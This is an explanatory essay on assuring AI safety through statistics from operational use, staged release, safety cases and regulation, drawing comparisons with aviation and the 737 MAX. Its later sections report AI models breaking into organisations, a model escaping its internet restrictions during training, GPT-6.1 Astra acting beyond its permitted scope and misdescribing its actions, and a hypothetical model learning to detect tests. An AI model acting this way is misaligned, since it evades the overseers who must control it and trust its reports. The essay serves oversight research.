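If an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is one in a billion, but thinks it could be as high as one in a thousand if the claim is wrong, the risk is at most about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. Proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would barely reduce the risk. In a starker hypothetical example from Strigini (2025), 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights,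 and the other 10 per cent have one once in 100 flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000.

Safe use reduces doubt about the failure rate, but slowly. An assessor who starts with 80 per cent confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 missions without an accident before accepting a risk of one in 10,000, calculated using a method from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). People on those missions face more uncertainty than people on later ones.

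According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to building confidence through staged release if that confidence rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it if there is justified confidence beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear a greater risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage. Their defence works best for people who choose to take part, and is weaker for AI agents because the organisations that agents broke into during 2026 had not joined any trial.

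### When software is "proven in use"

Manufacturers sometimes want to reuse software that has run for years elsewhere. They may argue that its record makes it "proven in use", instead of showing that its makers followed today's development rules. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, includes an annex on the statistics for this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is informative, not binding.

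Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client with records of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. That looks like far more than the client needs, since about 30 million would support a rate of one failure in 10 million hours at 95 per cent confidence. But the calculation is valid only if several conditions hold:

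- The new use presents the same inputs, with the same frequencies, as the old one.
- The chance of failure stays constant.
- Somebody has detected and recorded every failure.
- Nothing left over from one run affects the next.

Ladkin and Littlewood use "the same inputs" to mean identical inputs, not similar ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode that disrupts its normal work. The supplier leaves this mode out of the operating record because ordinary users never need it. If the new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though every other input matches the record.

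A dependency can also stay hidden because the conditions that would reveal it have never occurred. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that their software didn't rely on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of operation with a good GPS signal would have revealed this.

A chatbot with fixed weights comes closest to meeting the last condition if it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, because the developer can then count every conversation as a separate run. If it does remember them, a mistake in one conversation can cause failures in many others. The condition that somebody detects every failure is even harder to meet, as the example of plausible but wrong medicine doses shows.

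The records also need enough detail to distinguish kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records from a safety monitor that can intervene in a self-driving car's plans. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two unnecessary interventions and misses two dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell whether all four were missed dangers. They find that assessors who use such coarse data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. An AI company has the same problem if it counts "incidents" without separating needless refusals from harmful answers.

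An intervention also prevents analysts from observing what would have happened without it. If a car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts replay the recorded situation in simulation without the intervention, and caution that the result depends on the simulation. An AI developer faces the same difficulty when a monitor stops an agent partway through a task.

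### When the system or its users change

Unchanging software in a stable setting can build up a long record of use. General-purpose AI rarely does, because developers keep updating it, connecting it to new tools and offering it to new groups of users. Bishop and colleagues warn that their model is certain to hold only if neither the system nor its use changes. For a frequently updated product, it may be valid only between updates.

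If the hypothetical chatbot's developer updated it every two weeks and treated each version as new, no version would handle more than 140 million requests. Under the 3/n bound, the developer could never support a claim that dangerous failures occur in fewer than about one in 47 million requests, even after ten years without a failure.

Discarding all the evidence from the previous version after an update is wasteful, since successive versions are usually alike in many ways. But counting all of the previous version's requests assumes that the update did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes an intermediate approach for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. The assessor in this example is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic situations.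 The assessor is also 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because the share of difficult situations falls from 14 to 9 per cent.

On those assumptions, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer. If the assessor already has 200 failure-free summer situations, adding the winter record raises their confidence from 84.4 to 89.9 per cent that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

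This is a favourable case, with an unchanged car moving into easier conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to the car's own software for future work, though other researchers have studied replacements that assessors believe to be improvements. An AI developer would need a different argument for each kind of change:

| Change | What the developer would have to show | What the old record can't cover |
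|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | The update made no dangerous failure more common | Faults that the update introduced |
| New tool | The tool can't turn a harmless mistake into a harmful action | Anything the model does with the tool |
| New group of users | Their requests are no more dangerous than those of existing users | Requests that earlier users never made |

Replaying past conversations can provide some of the evidence for a new version, but not for a tool that no past user had. Moving the chatbot from a general website to one for new parents would fail the test for new users, because far more of the questions there concern children's medicines.

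Staged release can cause this problem by itself. The first users are often employees or enthusiastic volunteers, who may use the system differently from the public. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. If a developer admits only careful users at first, their record can justify admitting more careful users, but it provides little evidence about how the system will perform with careless or hostile ones.

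### Models that learn during use

Today's large models generally keep the same weights between updates, although they can look up documents or remember facts about a user. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) examines what would happen if a model's weights changed continually as people used it. The essay describes this as fairly distant for frontier models but predicts strong commercial pressure for it, because users want a model that stops repeating a mistake after they correct it.

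The essay's example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. None of this requires an attack or a deliberate update. The model's training to refuse harmful requests isn't protected from these changes, because it is stored in the same weights.

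A clean record is then much weaker evidence of safety, because the failure rate is no longer constant. If the rate doubled every month, it would be 64 times higher after six months, and the long early period with few or no failures would make the model look much safer than it had become.

The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it crosses that limit. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that change. They could also check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, which might reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changes. According to the essay, none of these methods is fully developed. Of the four, a drift limit seems the easiest to include in a staged release, because developers would know when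 the old evidence no longer applies. But a small change in the weights could still cause a large change in behaviour, so developers would have to measure drift in behaviour too.

### Certification and repair in aviation

In aviation, incident reports and FAA repair orders back up the evidence required for certification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, operators promptly report all incidents and accidents, and investigators examine them dispassionately. The FAA's orders, called airworthiness directives, can require a workaround instead of a full correction.

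The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on this second part when the first has failed. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction, so it did not treat the malfunction as catastrophic. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight, and all 189 people on board died.

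The same aircraft had malfunctioned on its previous flight, and the crew had saved it by switching off the motor that was moving the tail. Their report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next day.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a correction. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the fleet.

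The first 737 MAX crash revealed the fault, the FAA had legal power over every plane, and engineers understood the cause within weeks. The second crash still happened because the FAA chose a workaround instead of grounding the plane. AI developers have usually had less information about their failures and no regulator with equivalent power. The 737 MAX therefore strengthens the case for setting the conditions for halting a system before anyone has to weigh an uncertain danger against the cost of a halt.

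### Attempts to join the two approaches in AI

A safety case can change as evidence from use arrives. According to Bishop and colleagues, UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, already takes this approach. The developer expresses the assumptions in its safety case as measurable quantities, such as how often a car comes too close to a pedestrian. If the measurements contradict an assumption, the developer has to revise the case or restrict the car. A chatbot's safety case might assume that it gives no more than one wrong medicine dose in a million answers. Pharmacists could test that assumption with a monthly audit. If they found a higher rate, the developer would block such questions until it had found the cause.

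In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training runs. The earlier timing makes sense after the break-ins by models that no customer had used. But the new model doesn't exist when the run begins, so the case has to rely on tests of the computing environment, the monitors and earlier models. Evidence about an earlier model applies to the new one only if the new one is no better at escaping, and developers usually train a new model hoping it will be more capable.

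Outside evaluators could check these arguments. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and accept external evaluation, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Both companies have promised to embed outside evaluators, who could then see training records and failed tests that the companies would never publish. Such evaluators are most useful if they can report unwelcome findings and the company has agreed beforehand which findings will stop its work, since without that agreement it can disregard what they report.

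Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model instead of offering it to the public. This limits how many requests the model receives and what kinds of people make them, and Anthropic can withdraw access if something goes wrong. But if Anthropic admits only organisations it trusts, even a perfect record can't show how the model would respond to the people Anthropic turned away.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and withheld it. CBS News quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when it was unsafe to do so, and described its actions inaccurately. It was also better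 than earlier models at persisting with difficult work. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, so training a model to give up less easily may also make it more likely to ignore a limit.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of test results. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Outsiders can't tell from a phrase like "extremely high bar" how far short the model fell or how close the next one will have to come to that bar to be released.

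The table lists what each arrangement needs to combine evidence gathered before use with correction afterwards. The last row describes what OpenAI did.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Who checks it | What should cause a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case updated from use | The original argument, then audits, incidents and near misses | The developer and an outside assessor | Measurements that contradict an assumption |
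| Safety case before training | Tests of isolation and monitoring, and results from earlier models | People who don't depend on the run going ahead | A way out, or misconduct that the monitor misses |
| Embedded evaluators | Models, training records and incident reports | The evaluators | A finding that the company agreed in advance to act on |
| Restricted access | Monitored use by approved customers | The developer, with reports from customers | Serious misuse or an unexpected kind of failure |
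| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of scope, permission and honesty | OpenAI | Results below OpenAI's own standard |

A rule for halting also has to work quickly. Mint reports that when a different OpenAI model got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The monitor worked well, but most of the exposure came after its alert.

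### What the law requires before release

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires a general-purpose model to pass an outside inspection before release, as an airliner must. The EU AI Act comes closest. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by simulating attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also agree to send the EU AI Office a safety report before release and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test the model. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

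For high-risk uses, such as some medical and hiring systems, the Act requires an assessment before the product goes on sale. Developers can do many of these assessments themselves, but an outside body must assess some products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment do not require a new one. This is a sensible legal version of a drift limit, but it depends on developers being able to predict what their systems will learn. The EU has postponed these duties, along with those on incident reporting, until at least December 2027.

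California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. California considered requiring independent audits but dropped the requirement before passing the law. Developers there must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, and they can comply by saying they used none.
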